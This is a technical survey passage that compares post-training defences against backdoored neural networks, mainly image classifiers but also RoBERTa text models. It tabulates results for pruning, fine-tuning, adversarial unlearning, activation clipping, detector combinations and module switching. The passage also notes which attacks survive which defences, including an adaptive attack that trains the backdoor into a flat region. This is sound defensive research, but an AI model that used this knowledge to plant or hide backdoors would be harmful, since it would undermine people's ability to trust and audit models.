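Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, try to avoid damage to shared units by learning which units pruning may touch at all. They give each channel two numbers between 0 and 1, h and s. A steep function pushes h towards 0 or 1. The channel's output is then multiplied by one of two masks:

mask = h + s·(1 − h)

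inverse mask = (1 − h) + s·h

If s is 1, both masks equal 1 and keep the channel; if s is 0, only one of them keeps it. Applying the mask should leave a clean network, and applying its inverse should leave a network that still contains the backdoor but has lost the units specific to the clean task.

The method uses the inverse mask to imitate the unknown trigger. For each clean image, it searches for an added pattern that changes the full network's prediction and has the same effect on the network with the inverse mask. Because that network lacks the clean-task units, the pattern must act through the remaining units, which should include those responsible for the backdoor. The method then adjusts h and s until the network with the ordinary mask gives the original prediction despite the pattern.

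Dunnett and colleagues tested this on eight attacks, four network designs and three datasets. The table gives median results for three pruning methods. Recovery shortfall measures how far the repaired network falls short of classifying triggered images correctly. Lower is better in every column.

| Clean images per class | Method | ASR | Clean accuracy reduction | Recovery shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
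| 2 | Fine-Pruning | 29.5 | 3.2 | 66.5 |
| 2 | ANP | 51.4 | 0.0 | 65.8 |
| 2 | Invertible masks | 5.6 | 17.3 | 38.9 |
| 10 | Fine-Pruning | 6.0 | 6.2 | 56.1 |
| 10 | ANP | 25.2 | 0.0 | 58.5 |
| 10 | Invertible masks | 4.7 | 9.8 | 28.5 |
| 100 | Fine-Pruning | 12.4 | 0.4 | 36.7 |
| 100 | ANP | 16.7 | 0.0 | 56.9 |
| 100 | Invertible masks | 4.2 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

Invertible masks remove far more of the backdoor than ANP does, and the network more often classifies triggered images correctly. The masks also reduce clean accuracy much more. The reduction is 17.3% with two images per class, which is too large to support Dunnett and colleagues' description of the increase as marginal.

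The method assumes that an added pattern, different for each image, can substitute for the trigger. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of shared units, because a unit with s = 1 stays in the network and keeps any role it has in the backdoor. A backdoor that used only such units would survive.

### Training on clean images

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor working, even when it involves every unit. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) fine-tuned four backdoored networks on all the clean images available. They tracked a clean loss, which is low when the network classifies clean images correctly, and a backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works. The clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. The training objective doesn't penalise the backdoor, so fine-tuning can lower the clean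 loss while the weights stay in the region where the trigger works.

A higher learning rate moves the weights further but lowers clean accuracy more. In Wu and Wang's tests with 500 images, doubling the learning rate cut the ASR of the blended attack from 47.2% to 10.2%, but it also doubled the average loss of clean accuracy over six attacks, from 3.5 to 7.0 points.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) adds a second network as a guide. *TimeGuard* (2026), a study of backdoors in forecasting models, describes the two steps of this method, known as NAD. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network, the teacher, on a small trusted set. The defender then fine-tunes the original network, the student, on the same data with the loss

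classification loss + β·(difference between the teacher's and the student's attention maps)

An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. If the teacher no longer responds at the trigger's position, the student learns not to respond there either. NAD therefore depends on plain fine-tuning having already weakened the backdoor in the teacher. Wei and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With 5% of the training data, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 1.5% for BadNets and 96.1% for a blended trigger, and after NAD it was 2.1% and 97.7%.

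### Unlearning the worst change to an image

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduced I-BAU, which gives the network something to unlearn. It looks for the change to the images that does the most harm and trains the network to resist it:

min over θ of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) }

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a clean image and y is its correct label. The inner search finds the single pattern δ, with size limited to C, that causes the most errors when added to all the images. In a backdoored network, this pattern should have a similar effect to the trigger. The outer step then changes the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Changing the weights also changes which pattern causes the most errors, and the "implicit hypergradient" of the title accounts for this.

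Defenders can use I-BAU without knowing the target class or the trigger. The I-BAU paper tests it on eleven attacks, reports that it is effective with as few as 100 clean images, and describes it as the only defence in the comparison that worked against all eleven. Its formula adds the same limited pattern to every image, although the paper says that the method makes no assumption about the trigger pattern. The formula therefore only roughly represents triggers that warp the image or use a pattern generated for each image.

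Wei and colleagues got much weaker results with I-BAU, which left an ASR of 50.5% for a blended trigger and 27.1% for the input-aware attack. It also cut clean accuracy on the blended model from 93.5% to 87.0%. Training a network to resist the worst possible pattern is harder than training it to ignore one trigger, and the network may lose useful features in the process.

### Flatter minima

FT-SAM keeps the ordinary training objective but changes how fine-tuning minimises it. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which solves

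min over θ of { max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) }

Each step moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the clean loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The resulting network still classifies clean images well after small changes to its weights. The method targets units with large weights, which have been linked to backdoors. It therefore assumes that the trigger works through such units, or at least through weights that this kind of training will change.

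With 5% of the training data, FT-SAM left the blended trigger with an attack success rate of 11.6%, compared with 96.1% after plain fine-tuning. Karim and colleagues object that FT-SAM is slow, because every step needs two passes through the network, and that it lowers clean accuracy. Accuracy falls mainly when clean images are scarce. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, the median reduction was 19.0% with two images per class, 3.6% with ten and zero with a hundred.

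Karim and colleagues' own repair, Fisher Information guided Purification, also seeks a flatter minimum. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. One penalty uses this matrix to smooth the loss, and another discourages changes to the weights that matter most for clean images. Splitting each layer's weight matrix into directions and their sizes, then training only the sizes, makes the method nearly five times as fast. The method uses between 0.1% and 10% of the training data. The evidence conflicts on its premise that backdoored networks sit in sharper minima, although the repair could work for other reasons.

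### Moving away from the backdoored weights

Wei and colleagues instead conclude that fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but stops too early to remove the backdoor. When they moved the weights further in a straight line past the point where fine-tuning ended, the backdoor loss rose substantially and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

Feature shift tuning (FST) had already used a related idea. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes FST as pushing the final classifier's weights away from their backdoored values, which forces the features below the classifier to shift. The method is based on the assumption that the backdoor depends on the match between these features and the original classifier.

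Distance-Driven Detoxification, or D3, makes distance the main goal. It minimises

−d(θ_s, θ_init) + λ·max(0, L(θ) − ε)

where θ_s are the current weights of the network's linear layers, θ_init are their backdoored values and d is the distance between them. The second term is zero as long as the clean loss L stays below ε, so the weights are free to move until accuracy begins to suffer. D3 also keeps the overall size of θ_s fixed. Otherwise it could gain distance by doubling every weight, which would leave the predictions almost unchanged.

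The table shows the ASR, in per cent, after each repair in Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 models. Each repair used 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images. LF is an attack that uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, across BadNets, Blended and LF.

| Repair | BadNets | Blended | LF | WaNet | Input-aware | Accuracy lost |
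|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 89.7 | 98.3 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 96.1 | 78.4 | 17.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 57.1 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| ANP | 4.9 | 84.9 | 40.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| NAD | 2.1 | 97.7 | 47.8 | 23.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| I-BAU | 1.2 | 50.5 | 45.0 | 5.2 | 27.1 | 5.8 |
| FT-SAM | 2.3 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| D3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

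The average leaves out WaNet and the input-aware attack because their clean accuracy is misleading. The models come from BackdoorBench, and Xu and colleagues found that its settings for these two attacks never lower the learning rate during training. Models trained with these settings therefore start out under-trained, and almost any further training on clean images improves them. Single runs can also be misleading. Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 57.1% on BadNets here, but Xu and colleagues found that it reduced the ASR to 5% or less on all eleven BadNets models they tested from the same benchmark.

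D3 has the lowest ASR in four of the five columns, and only Fine-Pruning beats it on the input-aware attack. Wei and colleagues justify D3 by assuming that the original weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, so that any move away from them must raise the loss. That inference is too strong, because a loss can stay level in some directions around a minimum. Distance from the original weights therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the backdoor stops working.

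An obvious countermeasure is for the attacker to deliberately train the backdoor into a flat region. In tests of this at the strongest setting, the blended trigger still worked 82.2% of the time after fine-tuning and 91.9% after FT-SAM, but only 2.7% after D3. However, D3 is sensitive to λ, which sets the balance between its two terms. Raising λ from 10 to 40 gives more weight to clean accuracy, but it increased the attack success rate of the ordinary blended attack from 0.2% to 23.4%. A defender who can't measure the attack success rate might make that change to gain half a percentage point of accuracy.

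### Steering and filtering activations

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) controls where fine-tuning moves the network's activations. It averages the activations of each class's clean images in a late layer to get a prototype for that class. If P_c is the prototype of an image's true class and P_t that of the target class, the direction from P_c to P_t is roughly the one in which a trigger pushes the image. The defence fine-tunes with the loss

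classification loss + λ·cos(angle between f(x) − P_c and P_t − P_c)

where f(x) is the list of the image's activations. The cosine is 1 when the activations have drifted from their own prototype straight towards the target's, 0 when they have drifted sideways and −1 when they have drifted the opposite way. Training therefore discourages drift towards the target class. The method assumes that the trigger moves activations in about this direction, and measurements on a backdoored network showed good agreement in the later layers.

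The defence uses about 5% of the training data. Its basic version also needs the target class, which A and colleagues propose to find with Neural Cleanse. They consider this detector reliable at identifying the class, but it missed most blended patches in tests by Wang, Xiang and colleagues. A and colleagues report that a second version, which doesn't need the target class, performs about as well.

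The method had the best average among the repairs compared over four datasets, on a score that combines attack success rate with clean accuracy. The paper also presents it as the first successful defence against triggers that are natural objects, such as sunglasses or a tattoo on a face. Fine-Pruning had removed a sunglasses backdoor seven years earlier, but the attacker in that case had pasted the same pair onto every face.

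Neural Polarizer filters the activations instead of retraining the network. The defender inserts a small linear layer between two existing ones and trains only the new layer, using adversarial changes to clean images as substitutes for the trigger. A linear layer can shrink activations in one direction and leave other directions alone. If a trigger adds 8 to the sum of two activations, and ordinary images vary mainly in the difference between those activations, the layer can suppress the sum and keep the difference. This works only if the trigger's effect can be separated this way, and the layer also removes any useful information in the suppressed direction. Like clipping, this method leaves the original weights unchanged, so the backdoor returns if the layer is removed.

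### The cost to models and classes that need no repair

Like clipping, these repairs can reduce accuracy in a model without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues measured this drop by training each model twice with the same settings, once with normal poisoning and once with at most ten poisoned images, too few for the trigger to work. The second version had 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before repair. Plain fine-tuning lowered this by 0.1 percentage points, NAD by 0.3, Fine-Pruning by 1.1, ANP by 2.5 and I-BAU by 5.7, which nearly doubled the number of errors.

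Average accuracy can also hide large losses in single classes. Song and colleagues compared each class's accuracy before and after six repairs. On a CIFAR-100 model with an input-aware backdoor, D3 cut the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, yet the worst-hit class lost about 25 points. For each repair, they chose the most accurate version with an ASR of at most 10%. A real defender can't select this way and may do worse.

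The largest loss came from ANP on a CIFAR-100 model with a BadNets backdoor. Overall accuracy fell by 1.9 points, but accuracy on one class, the attacker's target in all three runs, fell by 52 points. The units that ANP deleted had probably helped the network recognise genuine members of that class as well as the trigger. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that Song and colleagues report, the target class never lost the most accuracy, so a defender cannot protect the vulnerable class just by finding the target.

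## What is gained by combining defences?

Every defence described so far does badly on some attacks. Clipping hardly affects most chessboard backdoors, Fine-Pruning often leaves blended triggers working, and PT-RED misses patches. Two defences that fail on different attacks should cover more attacks together than either does alone. A defender can run several detectors, apply one repair after another, keep two versions of the network, or mix the parts of several models.

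### Flagging a model if either detector fires

PT-RED searches for faint additive patterns, while ABS suits patches and blends. Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran both and flagged a model if either one did, in *Universal Post-Training Backdoor Detection* (2022), which became *MM-BD*. The figures below come from the final version, which has 30 CIFAR-10 models for each attack.

The pair passes a model only if both detectors pass it, so if their errors are independent, the pair's pass rate should be the product of their individual pass rates. For clean models, this is 0.767 × 0.933 = 71.6%. For one-to-one BadNets backdoors, PT-RED misses 76.7% and ABS misses 53.3%, so the pair should miss 40.9% and catch 59.1%.

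| Models | PT-RED | ABS | Pair, if independent | Pair, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (share passed) | 76.7% | 93.3% | 71.6% | 66.7% |
| BadNets patch | 23.3% | 46.7% | 59.1% | 56.7% |
| Single-colour patch | 16.7% | 73.3% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Blended patch | 46.7% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| Additive single pixel | 93.3% | 66.7% | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| Additive chessboard | 100% | 26.7% | 100% | 100% |

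The table covers one-to-one attacks. Over all ten attacks, including the all-to-one versions, PT-RED caught 57.7% of the backdoored models, ABS caught 67.4%, and the two together caught 86.4%. If their misses were independent, the pair would have caught 87.5%, so the misses overlap only slightly more than they would by chance.

Combining PT-RED and ABS also causes more false alarms. Together they wrongly flagged a third of the clean models, compared with 23.3% for PT-RED alone and 6.7% for ABS alone. PT-RED flagged 7 of the 30 clean models and ABS flagged 2, so the pair should have flagged at most 9, but the published rate implies 10. The researchers may have run the detectors again for the combined test, or the table may contain an error. Even with 9, the false alarm rate would be 30%.

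A high false-positive rate matters most when backdoors are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 downloaded models have a backdoor. At the observed rates, the pair would catch about 4 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 32 of the 95 clean models. MM-BD would catch 4 or 5 and wrongly flag about 13. The pair also takes about fourteen times as long per model as MM-BD.

Adding detectors raises the false alarm rate if any one of them can flag a model. Ten independent detectors with a false alarm rate of 5% each would together flag 40% of clean models. To bring the total back to 5%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.5%, and stricter thresholds miss more backdoors. Requiring detectors to agree reduces false alarms but also detection. If PT-RED and ABS were independent, both would flag only 1.6% of clean models and 11% of models with one-to-one BadNets backdoors.

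A list of specialised detectors can never be complete because, as Li and colleagues argue, an attacker has an unlimited choice of embedding functions. This argument doesn't apply to a pair of universal detectors such as MM-BD and CEPA, but both rely on effects of overfitting, so they may miss the same models.

### Clipping, then changing the weights

Activation clipping does not change a model's weights, so a defender can follow it with a repair that does. Wang, Xiang and colleagues clipped CIFAR-10 models with MM-BM and then applied Fine-Pruning. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) for the two chessboard attacks, the average ASR for the other eight, and clean accuracy averaged over all ten.

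| Repair | Chessboard, one-to-one | Chessboard, all-to-one | Other eight attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.4% | 91.4% |
| Fine-Pruning | 31.9% | 52.4% | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| MM-BM | 99.4% | 99.5% | 7.5% | 89.4% |
| MM-BM, then Fine-Pruning | 55.2% | 53.1% | 1.8% | 90.0% |

On the eight patch, blend and single-pixel attacks, the combination beat either defence alone. It also had better clean accuracy than clipping alone, so the accuracy losses of two repairs do not simply add up. Fine-tuning probably regained some of the accuracy lost to clipping.

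Against the chessboard, the combination did much better than clipping alone but no better than Fine-Pruning alone. On one-to-one attacks, its average ASR was 23 points higher than Fine-Pruning's, though this gap may be due to chance because results varied so much between models, with standard deviations of 36 to 45 points. There is still no evidence that adding clipping helped.

Even the gain on the other eight attacks may not come from combining the defences. MM-BM alone had 20 clean images per class, while the combination had 500, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that clipping alone also improves with more images. The first version of the paper labels the last row of results as clipping followed by Fine-Pruning. The final version labels the same numbers as clipping alone, although its text still attributes them to the combination. If the new label is right, the whole improvement came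 from the extra images.

NAD might have been a better partner against the chessboard attacks. In the same experiments, NAD alone cut the ASR of both attacks to about 3%, using 250 images per class. But it also lowered clean accuracy to between 81% and 83%, so a defender would lose a lot of accuracy even on models without a chessboard backdoor.

*PAD-FT* shows more clearly what the second step adds, because it reports results before and after that step with the same images. The method needs the poisoned training set, so it is not a post-training defence in the sense used here. It measures how well the suspect model's prediction fits each training label and keeps the best-fitting images in each class as a substitute for a clean set. It then learns clipping bounds with MM-BM's objective and retrains only the last layer. The retraining encourages correct answers, and consistent ones when an image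 is flipped or its brightness or contrast changes.

Poisoned images can end up in this set, but the selection did little harm. ASR after clipping with the selected images was within about one point of ASR after clipping with MM-BM.

The benefit of retraining depended on how much of the backdoor clipping had left. These are averages over BadNets, blended and WaNet attacks:

| Dataset and poisoning rate | ASR, clipping only | ASR, with retraining | Clean accuracy, clipping only | Clean accuracy, with retraining |
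|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 25.6% | 7.4% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 11.7% | 8.8% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 62.4% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 66.7% | 62.0% |

In the first row, retraining removed most of the remaining backdoor and raised clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clipping had already disabled the backdoors, so retraining had almost nothing to remove and lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points. The worst case was the blended attack at a 10% poisoning rate, where accuracy fell from 62.9% to 50.6%. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell which situation applies.

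### Keeping the original network as well

A defender can keep the original network after clipping and compare its outputs with those of the clipped network. MMDF, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues built on MMAC, does this for every input. MMAC sets its clipping bounds to limit the classes' maximum margins, so clipping should reduce the margin of a triggered input much more than that of a clean one.

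Let c be the class that the original network predicts for input x. With g for the original logits and ḡ for the clipped ones, MMDF computes

S = [g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x)] − [ḡ_c(x) − max_{k≠c} ḡ_k(x)]

S is the amount by which clipping reduces the margin of class c. The defender computes S for each image in the clean set and fits a distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the results. MMDF flags an input if, under this distribution, the probability that a clean image has an S at least as large is below 0.005.

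MMDF gives the original network's answer for any input it does not flag. If it flags an input, the user can refuse to classify it or take the clipped network's best answer other than c.

This can work even when clipping has failed. Suppose a stop sign carries a trigger, and the original network gives "speed limit" a logit of 12 and "stop" a logit of 5. Clipping reduces the first logit to 5.5 and leaves the second at 5, so both networks classify the sign as "speed limit". But the margin has fallen from 7 to 0.5, so S is 6.5. If S averages 0.5 on clean images with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is about 3.1. MMDF therefore flags the sign, rules out "speed limit" and outputs "stop".

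On CIFAR-10, with 50 clean images per class, the comparison brought the ASR to 3.4% or less on all six attacks:

| Attack | ASR, MMAC | ASR, MMDF | Recovered accuracy, MMAC | Recovered accuracy, MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 26.2% | 0.45% | 52.1% | 67.4% |
| BadNets | 2.2% | 0.1% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| Blended patch | 4.0% | 1.2% | 85.2% | 86.9% |
| WaNet | 4.2% | 2.7% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
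| Input-aware | 1.7% | 3.4% | 81.9% | 80.8% |
| Clean-label | 1.7% | 0.01% | 85.8% | 86.8% |

The chessboard shows the largest gain, but its ASR overstates the improvement. Once MMDF flags an input, it rules out the original network's answer, which is usually the target class, but the new answer can still be wrong. MMDF misclassified about a third of the chessboard images, nearly all of them as classes other than the target. In the same comparison, I-BAU alone left a higher ASR of 3.2% but correctly classified 84.6% of these images. It used twice as many clean images as MMDF.

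The input-aware attack shows a weakness in MMDF. If MMDF fails to flag a triggered input, it returns the backdoored network's answer, even when the clipped network would have classified the input correctly. The same weakness probably explains why the ASR on all-to-all chessboard backdoors was higher with MMDF (10.0%) than with MMAC (2.4%). On one-to-one chessboard backdoors, which MMAC handles badly, MMDF cut the ASR from 58.0% to 4.6%.

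On clean models, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.0% with MMDF and to 87.5% with MMAC. When MMDF flags a clean image that the original network classified correctly, it rules out the right answer, so a loss of 2.4 points means that it flagged at least 2.4% of clean images. That is about five times the 0.5% that the threshold should allow. Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that a small clean set gives only a rough estimate of the normal range. Running two networks also roughly doubles the computation for each input.

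### Exchanging parts between models

Merging combines models rather than defences. Suppose a defender has two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network for the same task, and either may have a backdoor. The simplest way to merge them is weight averaging, which sets each weight to the mean of its two values. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead copy each part of the new network from one model or the other. They argue that a backdoor works through a chain of parts and that two models rarely have their backdoors in the same place, so mixing their parts should break both chains.

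They support this with a derivation for linear networks with two layers. Let W₁ and W₂ be the pretrained weights of the two layers, and let fine-tuning change them by A₁ and B₁ in model 1 and by A₂ and B₂ in model 2. If one ignores the product of two small changes, fine-tuning adds these terms to the network:

model 1: W₂A₁ + B₁W₁

model 2: W₂A₂ + B₂W₁

switched models: W₂A₁ + B₂W₁ and W₂A₂ + B₁W₁

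averaged model: half the sum of the terms for models 1 and 2

Li, Arora and colleagues prove that the switched models' outputs are, on average, at least as far from those of the two original models as the averaged model's outputs are. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the averaged model lies exactly midway between the two switched ones, and it would hold whether or not the changes encoded backdoors. Distance from a backdoored model also doesn't guarantee that the trigger stops working. The derivation makes switching plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

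Real networks offer far more ways to exchange parts. RoBERTa-large, a language model that the researchers adapted to classify text, has 24 layers with six modules each, so there are 144 choices. An evolutionary search looks for a good pattern by penalising connected modules that come from the same model, whether they are in one layer, in neighbouring layers or joined by a connection that skips layers. It also rewards using both models equally and varying the pattern between layers. The search took 2.6 hours on one processor and needs only the architecture, so a defender can reuse the result for other models that share it.

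Each pattern gives two candidates, because either model can play either role. To choose between them, the method creates an artificial input for each class and looks for a class whose internal features are unusually different from those of clean inputs. It then picks the candidate whose features on clean inputs are least like those of the suspicious class. This step needs 20 to 50 clean examples per class.

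The next table gives the average ASR after merging pairs of models. The text models classify film reviews as positive or not, and the image models are vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. PhysicalBA is an attack designed for triggers that are physical objects.

| Models merged | Weight averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| Text: rare words and a fixed sentence | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Text: rare words and synonyms | 62.2% | 40.4% |
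| Text: synonyms and sentence structure | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| Text: rare words and a clean model | 39.3% | 12.2% |
| Images: BadNets and WaNet | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| Images: BadNets and PhysicalBA | 39.6% | 18.5% |
| Images: PhysicalBA and a clean model | 10.1% | 10.1% |

A clean image model scores about 10% on this measure, so both methods almost completely disabled the backdoors in two of the three image pairs. Switching helped much more than averaging with the remaining pair, BadNets and PhysicalBA. The two triggers in that pair had almost identical ASRs after every kind of merging tested, which suggests that the network responds to them as much the same trigger. Averaging cannot dilute a backdoor that both models share, but switching may still break it if the models store it in different places.

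The method performs worst when the triggers are subtle changes to text. When one trigger was a choice of synonyms and the other a sentence structure, more than half of the attacks still worked after switching. Merging a backdoored model with a clean one can also leave a working backdoor. On a task that compares the meanings of two sentences, the rare-word trigger still worked 43.3% of the time after merging.

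Merging hardly affects clean accuracy, which is a clear advantage over clipping and pruning. The merged film-review models scored about 96% and the merged image models almost 99%, as the originals had. However, the defender needs a second model with the same architecture and task. That model need not be clean, so it is easier to find than a trusted reference model, but for an unusual task there may not be one.

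### When a second defence adds little

MMDF's results on German traffic signs show how two defences can fail together. Clipping with MMAC left the chessboard trigger with an average ASR of 19.1%, and comparing the two networks reduced this only to 18.0%. Both figures varied by more than 30 points between models. MMDF can detect a trigger only if clipping reduces the margin, so it has little to detect when the bounds barely affect the trigger. On CIFAR-10, clipping often reduced the margin without changing the answer, which was enough for detection.

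Pairing MM-BD with MMAC carries a similar risk, because both depend on the assumption that the target class has an excessive margin, which the Checkerboard attack breaks. Either would be better paired with a defence that does not depend on this assumption, such as I-BAU, which searches for harmful changes to images.

Repairing only the models that a detector flags reduces the average accuracy loss on clean models, but leaves undetected backdoors in place. On CIFAR-10, MMAC lowers a clean model's accuracy by 3.9 points. If a defender applies MMAC only to models that MM-BD flags, 13.3% of clean models lose this accuracy, and the average loss across all clean models falls to about half a point. However, MM-BD misses some clean-label backdoors that MMAC would have disabled.

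The order of repairs may also matter. Both sequences above clip first, so they fit the bounds to weights that the next step changes. Fine-tuning first would let the defender fit the bounds to the final weights, but fine-tuning would then start from a network in which the trigger still produces its full response. A fair test would compare both orders and each repair alone, using the same clean images, and would measure recovered accuracy, which neither experiment reports. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that adding fine-tuning to MMAC or MMDF could raise recovered accuracy on the chessboard and input-aware attacks, where many images remain misclassified despite a low ASR.

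## How do the defences compare on benchmark attacks?

Published results for the same repair can differ widely. After Fine-Pruning, a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked 3.5% of the time in tests by Cheng and colleagues and 86.5% of the time in tests by Wang, Xiang and colleagues. Both teams were comparing Fine-Pruning with their own clipping methods, UNIT for Cheng's team and MMAC for Wang and Xiang's. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that each team measured after repair. Neural Cleanse is used here as a repair that recovers a patch trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

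| Repair | Attack | Cheng and colleagues | Wang, Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | BadNets | 3.5% | 86.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | Input-aware | 82.2% | 4.1% |
| I-BAU | Input-aware | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| I-BAU | Clean-label | 5.5% | 35.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | WaNet | 1.0% | 99.6% |
| NAD | BadNets | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The gaps run in both directions, so neither team's tests were simply harder.

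### Which settings differ?

Architecture does not explain the gaps, because both teams used a ResNet-18. Their networks also performed similarly before repair. For example, the two networks with input-aware backdoors both classified about 91% of clean images correctly, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time on one and 94% on the other.

The two studies did use different amounts of clean data. Cheng and colleagues gave every repair 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. Wang, Xiang and colleagues gave Fine-Pruning 500 images and I-BAU 100, apparently per class, for totals of 5,000 and 1,000. If so, Fine-Pruning did far worse on BadNets in their tests despite having more data, and I-BAU did far better on the input-aware attack despite having less. Even if the counts are totals, a shortage of images can't explain the 86.5%, because Fine-Pruning reached 5.3% in Wu and Wang's tests with 500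 images in all.

A more likely cause of the BadNets gap is that the two teams used the name Fine-Pruning for different procedures. Cheng and colleagues pruned idle units and then fine-tuned the network. Wang, Xiang and colleagues write that Fine-Pruning, like clipping, does not alter the network's parameters, which suggests that they skipped the fine-tuning. That could make a large difference, since fine-tuning alone cut BadNets' success rate to 9.8% in the UNIT tests. However, clean accuracy on the blended-patch networks in the MMAC tests rose from 91.6% to 92.8% after Fine-Pruning, and pruning alone is unlikely to raise accuracy.

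A missing step does not explain the results for the input-aware attack either. Cheng and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.9% after fine-tuning alone and 82.2% after pruning followed by fine-tuning. They give no reason why pruning first made the result so much worse.

Neural Cleanse failed on WaNet in the MMAC tests, as expected, because no patch can reproduce a warp. It did remove the backdoor in the UNIT tests, but fine-tuning alone also left WaNet with an attack success rate of 2.9% there. The training included in the Neural Cleanse repair may therefore have removed the backdoor, whether or not the recovered patch was related to the trigger.

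The poisoning rate is another possible explanation. Cheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, while Wang, Xiang and colleagues do not state the rate for their main tests. *BackdoorBench* tested rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that, as the rate increased, the ASR remaining after fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse first rose and then fell sharply. It explains this using a clean-label attack. At a rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed it. At 10%, the network classified only 92% of them correctly, and fitting the rest changed it enough to weaken the backdoor.

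This may not carry over to other attacks. A clean-label attack poisons only images of the target class, which make up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. If the poisoning rate is a share of the whole training set, as is usual, then at a 10% rate the network never saw an unaltered image of that class, which alone could explain its lower accuracy. A lower poisoning rate in the MMAC tests could still explain why Fine-Pruning failed on BadNets, but this is only a guess.

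Tuning also differed. Cheng and colleagues tuned each competing repair for its best performance, while Wang, Xiang and colleagues mention no such tuning. On a clean-label backdoor, Cheng and colleagues found that small changes to settings such as the pruning ratio and learning rate caused large swings in the results of Fine-Pruning, NAD and ANP.

An unlucky run might explain the 62.5% that Cheng and colleagues report for I-BAU, since they give a single figure with no spread. Song and colleagues ran I-BAU three times on the same input-aware CIFAR-10 network, changing only the random seed and the sample of clean images. The ASR fell to 10% or less at some stage of the repair in two runs, but never did in the third. The MMAC figures are averages over several networks, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points for I-BAU on the input-aware attack and 17.4 points for Fine-Pruning on BadNets,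 so one bad run can't explain either result.

Results for fine-tuning alone against the input-aware attack also conflict. In their main tests, Song and colleagues never got the ASR down to 10% or less on any of three datasets, at any of the nine stages of training they checked. They did so on CIFAR-100 when they switched to a VGG-19 network. But Cheng and colleagues had reached 2.9% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the same architecture Song and colleagues used on that dataset.

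### Three thousand experiments

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published a much broader test alongside their review of 183 papers. They ran over 3,000 experiments, and the successful ones took more than 170 days of computing time. The tests covered four architectures, poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the clean-label attack NARCISSUS, and AdvDoor, which uses a universal adversarial change as its trigger. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100, and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). ImageNet-1K is the important addition because only about a fifth of the reviewed papers had used it.

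The table gives averages over attacks and architectures. The ranges cover the four poisoning rates.

| Defence | Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | CIFAR-100 | 68.3% | 61.8–65.1% | 20.5–33.2% |
| I-BAU | CIFAR-100 | 39.6% | 38.2–40.2% | 24.6–26.2% |
| Metasift | CIFAR-100 | 12.6% | 9.1–12.6% | 8.3–68.3% |
| NAD | ImageNet-1K | 0.1% | 0.1% | 42.9–50.0% |
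| I-BAU | ImageNet-1K | 1.2% | 1.0–2.1% | 0.1–4.4% |
| Metasift | ImageNet-1K | 70.9% | 70.8–71.1% | 0.1–1.4% |

On CIFAR-100, NAD gave one of the best combinations of low ASR and high accuracy. Networks without a backdoor averaged 79.9% accuracy before any defence. NAD still lowered this by nearly 12 points, and I-BAU lowered it by about 40.

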